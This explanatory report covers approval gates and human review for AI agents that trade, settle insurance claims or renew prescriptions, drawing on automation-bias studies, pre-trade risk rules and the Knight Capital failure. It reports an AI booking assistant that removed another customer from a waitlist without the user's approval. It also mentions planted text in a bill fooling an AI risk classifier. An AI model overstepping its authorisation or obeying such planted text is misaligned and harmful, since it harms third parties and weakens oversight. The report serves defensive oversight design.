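# Approval gates for AI agents in financial trading, insurance claims and prescribing

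## What an approval gate is and what it has to stop in each sector

An approval gate is a check that an AI system's proposed action must pass before the action takes effect. The check can be software, a person, or software that refers some cases to a person. AI systems can now place trades, pay or refuse insurance claims and renew prescriptions, and a mistake in any of these can lose someone money or harm their health before anyone has looked at it.

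An agent is an AI system that carries out steps in other systems as well as producing text. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, says there is no consensus definition, but most agents do some of their own planning and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists trade execution agents among the types that brokers have begun to explore. These agents analyse the market, form a strategy and carry out the transactions, with varying degrees of human oversight.

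Most recent agents run on a language model, which can only produce text. To act, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function ("pay", "send order") and fills in the parameters. Another program then runs the function. The gate belongs between these two steps. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that agents still lack a standard mechanism at this point, so whether a call goes ahead depends on either the model's training or whatever input checks the application's developers wrote.

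### One payment, from proposal to record

Suppose an insurer's agent has read a hospital bill and proposes to pay the hospital $9,400. (The insurer and its numbers are invented.)

The gate starts with a rule that determines whether the payment goes straight through or waits. The simplest rule is a threshold, meaning an amount, risk score or category above which the gate holds an action for approval. If the insurer has set it at $5,000, this payment waits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a fuller version in which deny rules block some actions outright, allow rules then let low-risk ones through, and a person reviews the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA would also hold actions that are merely unusual, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work.

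AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against leaving this sorting to a language model that reads the same documents as the agent. Text planted in the hospital bill could cause the model to classify the payment as low-risk. Ordinary code that compares $9,400 with $5,000 doesn't have this weakness. Standing approvals also carry a risk, because someone who clicks "always allow" for this hospital approves every later bill without seeing it. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific operation and not allowing them for the riskiest operations.

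The held payment now goes to the approver, the person whose consent the gate requires, who needs information to judge it. AWS would show the approver the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. IMDA asks for a short, clear request that states the risk, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further when it built a software approver for its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers removed the agent's own explanations from the software's input so that the agent's arguments could not lead to a bad approval. People may respond differently from software, and an approver with no explanation at all may be slower. Still, the bill and the policy terms would probably help this approver more than the agent's argument for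 paying.

The approver can then consent, refuse or correct the amount, and IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk actions. Because the approver may be unavailable, a gate also needs a time limit and a plan for when it runs out. AWS's guidance is to escalate to a second reviewer or a manager and, if neither responds, to use a safe fallback that usually blocks the action.

An agent can also escalate a case, which means handing it to a person instead of deciding it, for example because a bill is illegible. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries recommend that agents stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain. This works only if the uncertainty is detected, whereas a threshold applies however the agent interprets the case. An agent that confidently misreads a bill will propose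 the payment instead of escalating.

After the decision, the gate has to make sure that the agent carries out the approved action and nothing else. Approval offers little protection if the agent can pay without it, or can get approval for $9,400 and send $94,000. IMDA prefers controls in the system to instructions in the agent's prompt, because an agent may bypass or lose track of an instruction. In one of the AWS designs, the workflow pauses and issues a token, and resumes only when a separate approval application, which holds the credentials, returns that token. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, does something similar for payroll. The human resources director issues a credential for one monthly run, with a ceiling on the bank transfer, and hardware blocks any action the credential doesn't cover. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions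 only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

Last, the gate leaves a record and, where possible, a way to undo the action. AWS's list of what to record covers the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. A hospital payment can be followed by a demand for a refund, but there are some actions the agent cannot undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in an Australian gym-booking system that reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Only a gym class was at stake, but the loss fell on someone other than the user.

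### Checks before the action and checks after it

Software can check every proposed action at machine speed, but only for the faults it was built to find. Depending on the design, the person submitting the action may be able to override the software. A human approver can consider circumstances that no rule covers, but people who approve actions all day tend to approve too many. Both checks happen before the action. Sampling review checks a fraction of actions after they have taken effect, so it doesn't stop any by itself, but it can find errors that can still be corrected and show that the rules need changing.

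*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the choice among such checks as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool, and working systems do combine them. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent completes about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off on the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Fortnightly audits are enough for the first group because every action in it is reversible, which is not true of an insurer's refusals to cover operations.

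### How much gets through

The basic arithmetic of a gate is

expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × L

where N is the number of proposed actions, p the share of them that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions that the gate stops, and L the average loss from each one that it misses. With 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them harmful and a gate that stops 80% of those, 100 harmful actions arrive and 20 get through. At $500 each, that is $10,000 a day.

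Two things go into c: the share of harmful actions that the rule holds, and the share of those that the approver then refuses. If half of the insurer's bad payments are below $5,000, c cannot rise above 50%, however careful the approver is. Nor can anyone take a good approver for granted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous coding commands, against 89% for the company's own software, which in the example would leave 86 or 11 harmful actions a day. (Anthropic sells the software and commissioned the test, and nobody was trading or prescribing in it.)

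Whether an agent is useful can depend on how well its human reviewers are assumed to perform. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases a business would have to send to human review to reach a given reliability. When the assumed success rate of that review fell from 90% to 80%, with the agents' performance unchanged, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

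The formula leaves out the good actions that a gate holds up. Including them adds N × (1 − p) × f × D, where f is the share of good actions that the gate wrongly blocks or delays and D is the cost of each. Anthropic's software approver illustrates the trade-off between blocking good actions and missing harmful ones. It has a fast filter that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic found that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The miss rates are imprecise because they rest on only 52 real cases.

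At those rates, with the example's 9,900 good actions and 100 harmful ones a day, the filter alone would block about 840 good actions and let 7 harmful ones through. The full system would block 40 good actions and let 17 harmful ones through. The second stage therefore allows 800 more good actions but also 10 more harmful ones, which is worthwhile if letting a harmful action through does less than about 77 times as much damage as blocking a good one. That may well be true for a coding tool, where a blocked agent can often find another way. In prescribing, letting a harmful action through and blocking a good one can both injure patients.

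Review itself also costs money, which raises the question of how much to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model, expressly not an estimate. Let a be the share of actions that go ahead without review, r the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action (p × L in the notation above), and β the degree to which errors breed further errors. The cost per action is then

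T(a) = r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

If β is zero, the best policy is to review everything when h exceeds r and nothing otherwise. If errors spread, the minimum is at a = (r − h) / (2βh), or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if that value falls outside that range. In the book's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should run unreviewed 78% of the time. This falls to 8% when expected harm is four fifths of the review cost, and to zero once harm exceeds the review cost.

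Errors can spread to later steps, which is another reason to check partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Well-placed intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end.

The model wrongly treats every reviewed action as harmless, as if c were 100%. *CASEL* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks, counts only the harm that an intervention removes. In this report's terms, review is worthwhile when c × p × L is greater than r. In the running example, c × p × L is 0.8 × 0.01 × $500, or $4 an action, so a review that costs $3 is worthwhile. If the approver catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the benefit falls to 68 cents and the same review loses money.

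CASEL also gives a way to test a threshold against past cases. The test measures the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, among n past actions below the threshold, then adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, 1,000 past actions give a margin of 3.9 percentage points, which is not much help when the harm rate is around 1%. A one-point margin requires about 15,000 actions. A large insurer has that many claims on file, but a clinic trying out a renewal agent probably doesn't have that many renewals. The guarantee also covers all actions below the threshold as a group, so the test could miss a much higher harm rate in a subgroup, such as renewals for patients with failing kidneys.

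### Trades, claims and prescriptions compared

The meaning of each of these quantities differs somewhat across the three sectors. The table separates payment of a claim from denial (an insurer's refusal, in whole or part, to pay for or authorize something) because an insurer can err by paying a claim it should deny or by denying one it should pay.

| Proposed action | How fast it takes effect | Can anyone undo it? | Whom a mistake harms | Error the gate mainly targets |
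|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Milliseconds | Usually only by trading back, at the new price | The firm, its clients, and other investors if the order moves the market | Sending a wrong order |
| Claim payment | Seconds to days | Partly, if the insurer can recover the money | The insurer and, through premiums, its customers | Paying a false or excessive claim |
| Claim denial | Once the insurer issues it | An appeal can reverse the decision but not the delay | The patient or policyholder | Refusing what the policy covers |
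| Prescription renewal | Minutes to days, when the pharmacy dispenses the drug | Until the patient takes it | The patient | Renewing a drug that is no longer safe |

Nobody can read a trading order in the milliseconds before it executes, so where orders are sent that fast, software has to check them and people can only approve the strategy and its limits beforehand. Insurance claims and prescription renewals leave time for a person to review them, at least in principle, but people disagree about which cases should get that review.

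The standard advice to block an action when no approver answers also suits some sectors better than others. Blocking a trade is often harmless, but not if the firm was trying to get out of a losing position. Blocking a claim payment inconveniences the hospital. Holding a denial leaves the patient waiting, and may also delay treatment if the denial concerns prior authorization (the insurer's decision before treatment on whether it will pay). Blocking a prescription renewal can also leave a patient without treatment. Utah is trying out an AI system that renews prescriptions, and a gate on such a system can injure a patient by approving a drug that now interacts with another, or by refusing an epilepsy drug to someone with three tablets left. Blocking is a safe fallback there only if a clinician picks up the case before the tablets run out.

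## How reliably people catch errors when asked to approve an AI's action

To estimate how many errors an approver is likely to catch, researchers have mostly given professionals flawed AI advice and counted how often they followed it. Approving a wrong action is probably easier than following wrong advice, because a doctor who accepts advice still has to act on it, while one who approves an agent's finished proposal only has to click.

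### Why approvers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. On this account, approvers may skip checks because a system that is usually right gives them little reason to spend attention on it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This is a problem for insurers, because a forty-page hospital bill has more room for errors than a one-page bill and is also harder to check.

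Repeated requests reduce attention further. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. Its paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous coding commands overall, but their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. People can also get used to software warnings. This may have happened to the Citigroup trader who dismissed a string of them in 2022 and to doctors who click away drug alerts.

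People also miss errors because errors are rare. If 1% of actions are harmful, an approver who handles 160 a day sees one or two harmful ones. Nearly every approval turns out well, and the approver may never hear about the few that don't, so people get into the habit of approving. It is hard to say how much rarity alone lowers the catch rate, because experimenters usually plant errors in a fifth to a half of the cases. A trial with 1% errors would need thousands of cases. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, was closer to real conditions and had a very low catch rate, but it also differed from the other experiments in its participants and task.

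Reviewing 10,000 actions at 3 minutes each takes 500 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 62 or 63 people working without breaks. Ten reviewers have only 80 hours in that day, or 29 seconds per action. Nobody can compare a hospital bill with a policy in 29 seconds, and doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly signed off denials faster than that. If the firm won't hire more reviewers, it has to hold fewer actions for approval or accept that most of the reviews are nominal.

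More time doesn't help if the approver is reading the wrong document. If the insurer's agent misreads a $4,900 bill as $9,400 and also writes the approver's summary, the summary will give $9,400 too, and even the most careful approver won't see the mistake without checking the bill. Anthropic has some evidence of this from its software approver, which got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it was also shown the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Explanations may not help human reviewers either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the harm.

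### Experiments with doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

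Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice on only three, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. The doctors had 12.5 minutes per case, four times the allowance in the calculation above, and knew that AI makes mistakes, so neither haste nor ignorance seems enough to explain the result. Because no group worked without AI, the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

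*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' unaided answers with those they gave after seeing an AI system's answer. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

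On average, then, the AI helped considerably. The 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong are more relevant to an approval gate, and in 17 of them (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that the physicians weren't deferring blindly, since they also rejected about a third of the correct advice that would have fixed their own mistakes. The AI made these errors itself, which is more realistic than planting them. But the questions were multiple-choice, and no patient depended on the answers.

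The task closest to approving an agent's action was reviewing replies that an AI had already drafted. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it (summarized in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025), and all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error (Medical Economics). Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The sample is small, and no comparison group wrote its own replies, so nobody can tell how many errors the physicians would have made unaided.

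Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but how much it helps varies between studies. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, compared correct AI estimates of breast cancer risk with deliberately wrong ones. Residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Residents early in their training accounted for the decline, while advanced residents held steady. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, even among very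 experienced ones, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists were misled into adopting an AI error in 12 of the 120 observations where the AI was wrong, or 10%. This rate is lower than in the other experiments, perhaps because reading slides is the pathologists' own job and they had the tissue in front of them. Across all 5,264 observations, the rate was only 0.2%, mostly because the AI was seldom wrong rather than because pathologists caught its errors.

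### Evidence from lending

Several researchers have studied loan decisions, which are closer to claims work, but few have counted how many AI errors the reviewers caught. Similar experiments with claims handlers or fraud investigators seem scarce.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, but participants followed the advice in 55% of cases with either one.

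Participants followed the AI's discriminatory advice as readily as its fair advice. Their 55% rate of agreement with the AI doesn't suggest blind obedience, since choosing at random between two applicants would produce about 50%. But they had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice, because their pay depended on how the chosen applicant performed and the discriminatory model predicted more accurately in the researchers' tests (91.7% against 84.5% in banking). In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A reviewer may therefore recognize a problem and still approve the action if their employer rewards something other than preventing it.

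People can also improve on a good algorithm. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes his field experiment with loan evaluators, only some of whom could see which factors had driven the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the factors didn't make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose better when to disagree, mainly where the factors appeared to contradict each other. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no error rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

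This appears to conflict with the evidence that explanations fail to help. The difference may be that Lu's evaluators saw separate factors, which they could compare with each other and with the application, while a fluent paragraph from an agent tends to hide contradictions. This is a guess, since none of these studies compared the two formats directly.

An approver who has only the agent's own data can add less than one who knows something the system doesn't. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed loans by a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their interests diverged from the lender's.

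### What acceptance rates can and cannot show

Coding agents have produced the most field data on approval, because they ask permission many times a day. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier report. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

People may well approve requests without checking them, but a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. An excellent approver who refuses all of these, plus 2% of the good ones out of caution, accepts about 97%. An inattentive approver who refuses 3% at random also accepts 97%, including about 97 of every 100 harmful requests. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, so the test with planted commands is much better evidence than the acceptance rate, even though the testers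 were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

The acceptance rate also excludes commands that run without a request for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These choices could raise or lower the acceptance rate. The remaining requests involve riskier commands, because routine ones are already allowed, and more careful users, because the most careless are no longer asked.

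People who approve everything may still be watching. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarizes research in which experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise code that can be restored from an earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers, because stepping in even a minute late may not stop the payment.

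Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with its software approver. This comparison measures harm rather than approval clicks, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

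### Adding a second check

A common response to unreliable review is to add another reviewer. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 20% of what the first let through, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both miss exactly the same actions, the second adds nothing and together they miss 20%. In between, the combined miss rate is

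0.04 + 0.16ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). At ρ = 0.5 the pair misses 12%. With 100 harmful actions a day, that means 4, 12 or 20 get through, and a firm that knows only each reviewer's own miss rate can't tell which.

Two reviewers tend to miss the same errors when they rely on the same thing. Two people reading the same wrong summary will probably both approve the action. A second approver who can see that the first has approved it may also miss the error, and two AI models that learned from similar data may both miss it.

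Anthropic's test provides real numbers for the same calculation. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the software missed 116 and the testers missed 910. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the software missed, matching their overall catch rate of 13.6%. They caught 6. Adding the human check to the software therefore cuts the missed commands from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4% of the total. The improvement is small partly because the testers caught few commands overall, and partly because they caught an even smaller share of those the software missed.

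### Remedies and the evidence for them

Of the proposed remedies, an independent second opinion has the most direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is real but could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. Overlapping errors also remain a problem, because if all three models share ChatGPT's error, the light turns green and probably makes the physician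 less careful.

The standard advice is to send people fewer approval requests. AWS warns that routing every action through human review produces rubber-stamping. The evidence for this advice is indirect. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval but only 3% of its permission requests, which fits the idea that people examine requests more carefully when they are rarer and more important. However, users may also reject a plan because they want a different one rather than because they found an error.

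The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% over a session gives some idea of the trade-off between reviewing more actions and keeping approvers alert. If a rule holds only half of the harmful actions for approval, but the approver stays fresh and catches 17% of those, the gate stops 8.5% of all harmful actions. A tired approver who sees every action stops 5%. Either way, the gate misses more than 90% of harmful actions, so fewer requests alone would not make it safe. The extra time to review each action could matter more. If the rule holds 1,000 actions instead of 10,000, the same 500 hours allow half an hour for each instead of three minutes.

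There is only weak evidence that asking approvers to decide before they see the AI's answer prevents automation bias. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI disagreed. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tried AI both as a first and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the gain didn't depend on the doctor going first. Deciding first does leave a record of the approver's initial decision, which lets a firm count how often people abandoned a correct decision after seeing the AI's answer. But it also requires the approver to do the whole task, which nobody can do in 29 seconds per action.

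There is better evidence for giving approvers access to the original records. In Chanda's study, when the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's cited sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Looking at sources evidently helped people reject unsupported claims, but the AI had chosen the sources, and a passage that seems to support a wrong answer can be more persuasive than no passage. The physicians weren't randomly assigned to good or bad citations, so the harder questions may also have had the more misleading ones. An approver at the insurer should therefore be able to open the whole bill and the whole policy, not just the lines the agent picked out. This recommendation follows from how the error arises, but none of these experiments tested it.

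Planting test errors is a well-established way to measure review, and most of the experiments above depend on it. These experiments do not show whether planted errors also keep approvers alert, but a firm can use them to estimate its own catch rate. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes up to about 100 planted errors. If one in every 100 actions contains a planted error, an approver who handles 160 actions a day will see that many in about three months. The firm also has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect if someone approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text its testers saw and keeping the underlying command harmless. An insurer would need a similar arrangement to prevent payment of a fake claim.

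## Automatic limits on trading orders

Long before language models could place trades, trading firms built software to check orders that arrive too fast for a person to approve. The software compares every order with pre-set limits in the same way, whether it came from a person, a conventional trading program or an AI agent.

### One order through six checks

Suppose a client's trading program should buy 400 shares of a company at no more than $50.10 each, or $20,040 in all. A fault adds three zeros, so the client's broker receives an order for 400,000 shares, worth $20.04 million. (The numbers are invented, and real firms may run the checks in a different sequence.)

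The broker's software first checks whether this client may trade this share. It would reject the order if, for example, the client worked for the company and staff were not allowed to trade its shares. No restriction applies to this client, so the order passes this check.

The next check is the price band. The share last traded at $50, and the broker accepts prices within 5% of that, from $47.50 to $52.50. The order passes this check too, because its price is normal and the extra zeros are in the quantity.

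The size check stops the order because it exceeds both of the broker's limits, 50,000 shares and $1 million per order. Brokers need both because a cap on the number of shares would still let through very large sums in expensive shares, while a cap on value would still let through very large numbers of cheap ones. Many brokers also compare an order's size with the share's average daily volume, since an order for 400,000 shares in a company that trades 500,000 a day would probably push up the price even if the client could afford it.

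Without the size limit, the order would go on to three more checks. It would pass the duplicate check because there was no identical order within the last second. The credit check would reject it because the client has already used $3 million of a $5 million limit and the order is for $20 million. It would pass the message-rate check because the limit is 100 messages a second and only one has arrived.

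Only two of the six checks would catch this mistake, and a different mistake could get past one of those two. The program might instead repeat itself, sending 1,000 orders of roughly 400 shares each, at 20 orders a second.

| Check | Broker's limit | One order for 400,000 shares | 1,000 orders for about 400 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted instrument | Client may trade this share | Passes | Pass |
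| Price band | Within 5% of the last price | Passes | Pass |
| Order size | 50,000 shares and $1 million | Rejected | Pass |
| Duplicate orders | No identical order within a second | Passes | Pass, because the sizes vary |
| Credit | $2 million remaining | Rejected | Rejected after about 99 orders |
| Message rate | 100 a second | Passes | Pass |

The credit limit stops the second fault after about five seconds, but only if the software counts each order when the client sends it. If it counts only completed trades, and reports of those arrive late, many more orders can reach the market.

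Smaller slips are harder to catch. With two extra zeros, the order is for 40,000 shares, which is under the share limit but over the value limit. With one extra zero, it is for 4,000 shares, costs $200,400 and passes all six checks. The broker could lower the limits to catch this order too, but it would then reject orders from clients who really want 4,000 shares. The checks can detect that an order is large for this broker and this client, but not that it is larger than the client intended.

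### What the US and EU rules require

US brokers must run most of these checks under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, and to those that let customers do so under the broker's identifier. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged individually or over a short period. In addition, the broker must block trades in securities that a customer may not trade, keep unauthorized people out of its trading systems and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

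The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". If a customer with a fast trading program ran the checks itself, it could change its own credit limit, which would then give the broker little protection. The rule allows one exception, which is that a broker can assign specific regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the ultimate client better. The original broker keeps control of the financial limits and remains responsible for the checks it assigned. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of faults and good practices at US brokers, describes firms that broke the exclusive control requirement by letting a trading venue set their financial thresholds.

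At least once a year, the broker has to review whether the controls work and document the review. Its chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm. It sets different controls for different risks: checks before an order reaches the venue, real-time alerts during trading, and controls on market and credit risk afterwards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, summarizes the wider EU requirements in an annex to its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup. The checks before an order is sent must cover price, value, volume, number of messages, each trader's permissions, and market and credit risk. Firms must also test a system fully before using it, including with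 the trading venue, and a designated senior manager must authorize its release and any substantial update. Every year the firm assesses itself and writes a validation report, which covers stress tests as well as the controls.

Article 12 of the EU standard also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all venues. In practice, a kill switch also has to stop new orders, because a faulty program may replace the cancelled ones. It can't reverse completed trades. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't name kill switches or message rates, but its general duty to manage the risks of market access can cover both.

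The US rule may soon change slightly. In June 2026, the SEC (2026) included Rule 15c3-5 in a package of proposed amendments that mostly concern other matters. According to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), the SEC voted on 11 June to propose repealing Rule 611, which protects the best displayed prices from trades at worse ones, and allowed 60 days for comments after official publication. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the change to Rule 15c3-5 as a conforming amendment. The 2011 text refers to Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the proposal should not affect the limits on orders. The UK kept a copy of the EU standard when it left the EU and can amend it separately, so a firm that trades in both places needs to check both versions.

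### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block stops an action, and the person submitting the action cannot override it. A soft block is a warning that the person can dismiss. Brokers use soft blocks for orders that are unusual but often legitimate, such as a large purchase by a pension fund.

People tend to click warnings away, and a soft block also relies on the trader who entered the order to catch the error. A trader who has typed the wrong number usually believes it is right. FINRA's list of good practices addresses this by adding other people to the process. Staff follow written steps when an order triggers a soft block and record why they released the order, and a supervisor separately reviews those reasons.

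Someone at the firm can usually raise the limit that a hard block enforces. FINRA found that some brokers changed credit thresholds during the day without requiring approval, or had no adequate procedure for reversing temporary increases. Because a hard block restrains only the trader, the firm needs a separate procedure to control whoever sets the limit.

Rejecting an order can also cause a loss. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms in the UK, describes a case at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018. A client was moving 3,516,027 shares from another bank, and Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange did not accept orders above €20 million, so it rejected both orders. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares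 back into the closing auction. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase had no price limit and no sale to offset it, so it drove up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's block worked as designed, but Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

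Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because one server was running old code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight's order router split each customer order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when a parent order had been filled.

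In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that they were filled but didn't pass this information to the router. Over 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing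 $3.15 billion of shares it had sold.

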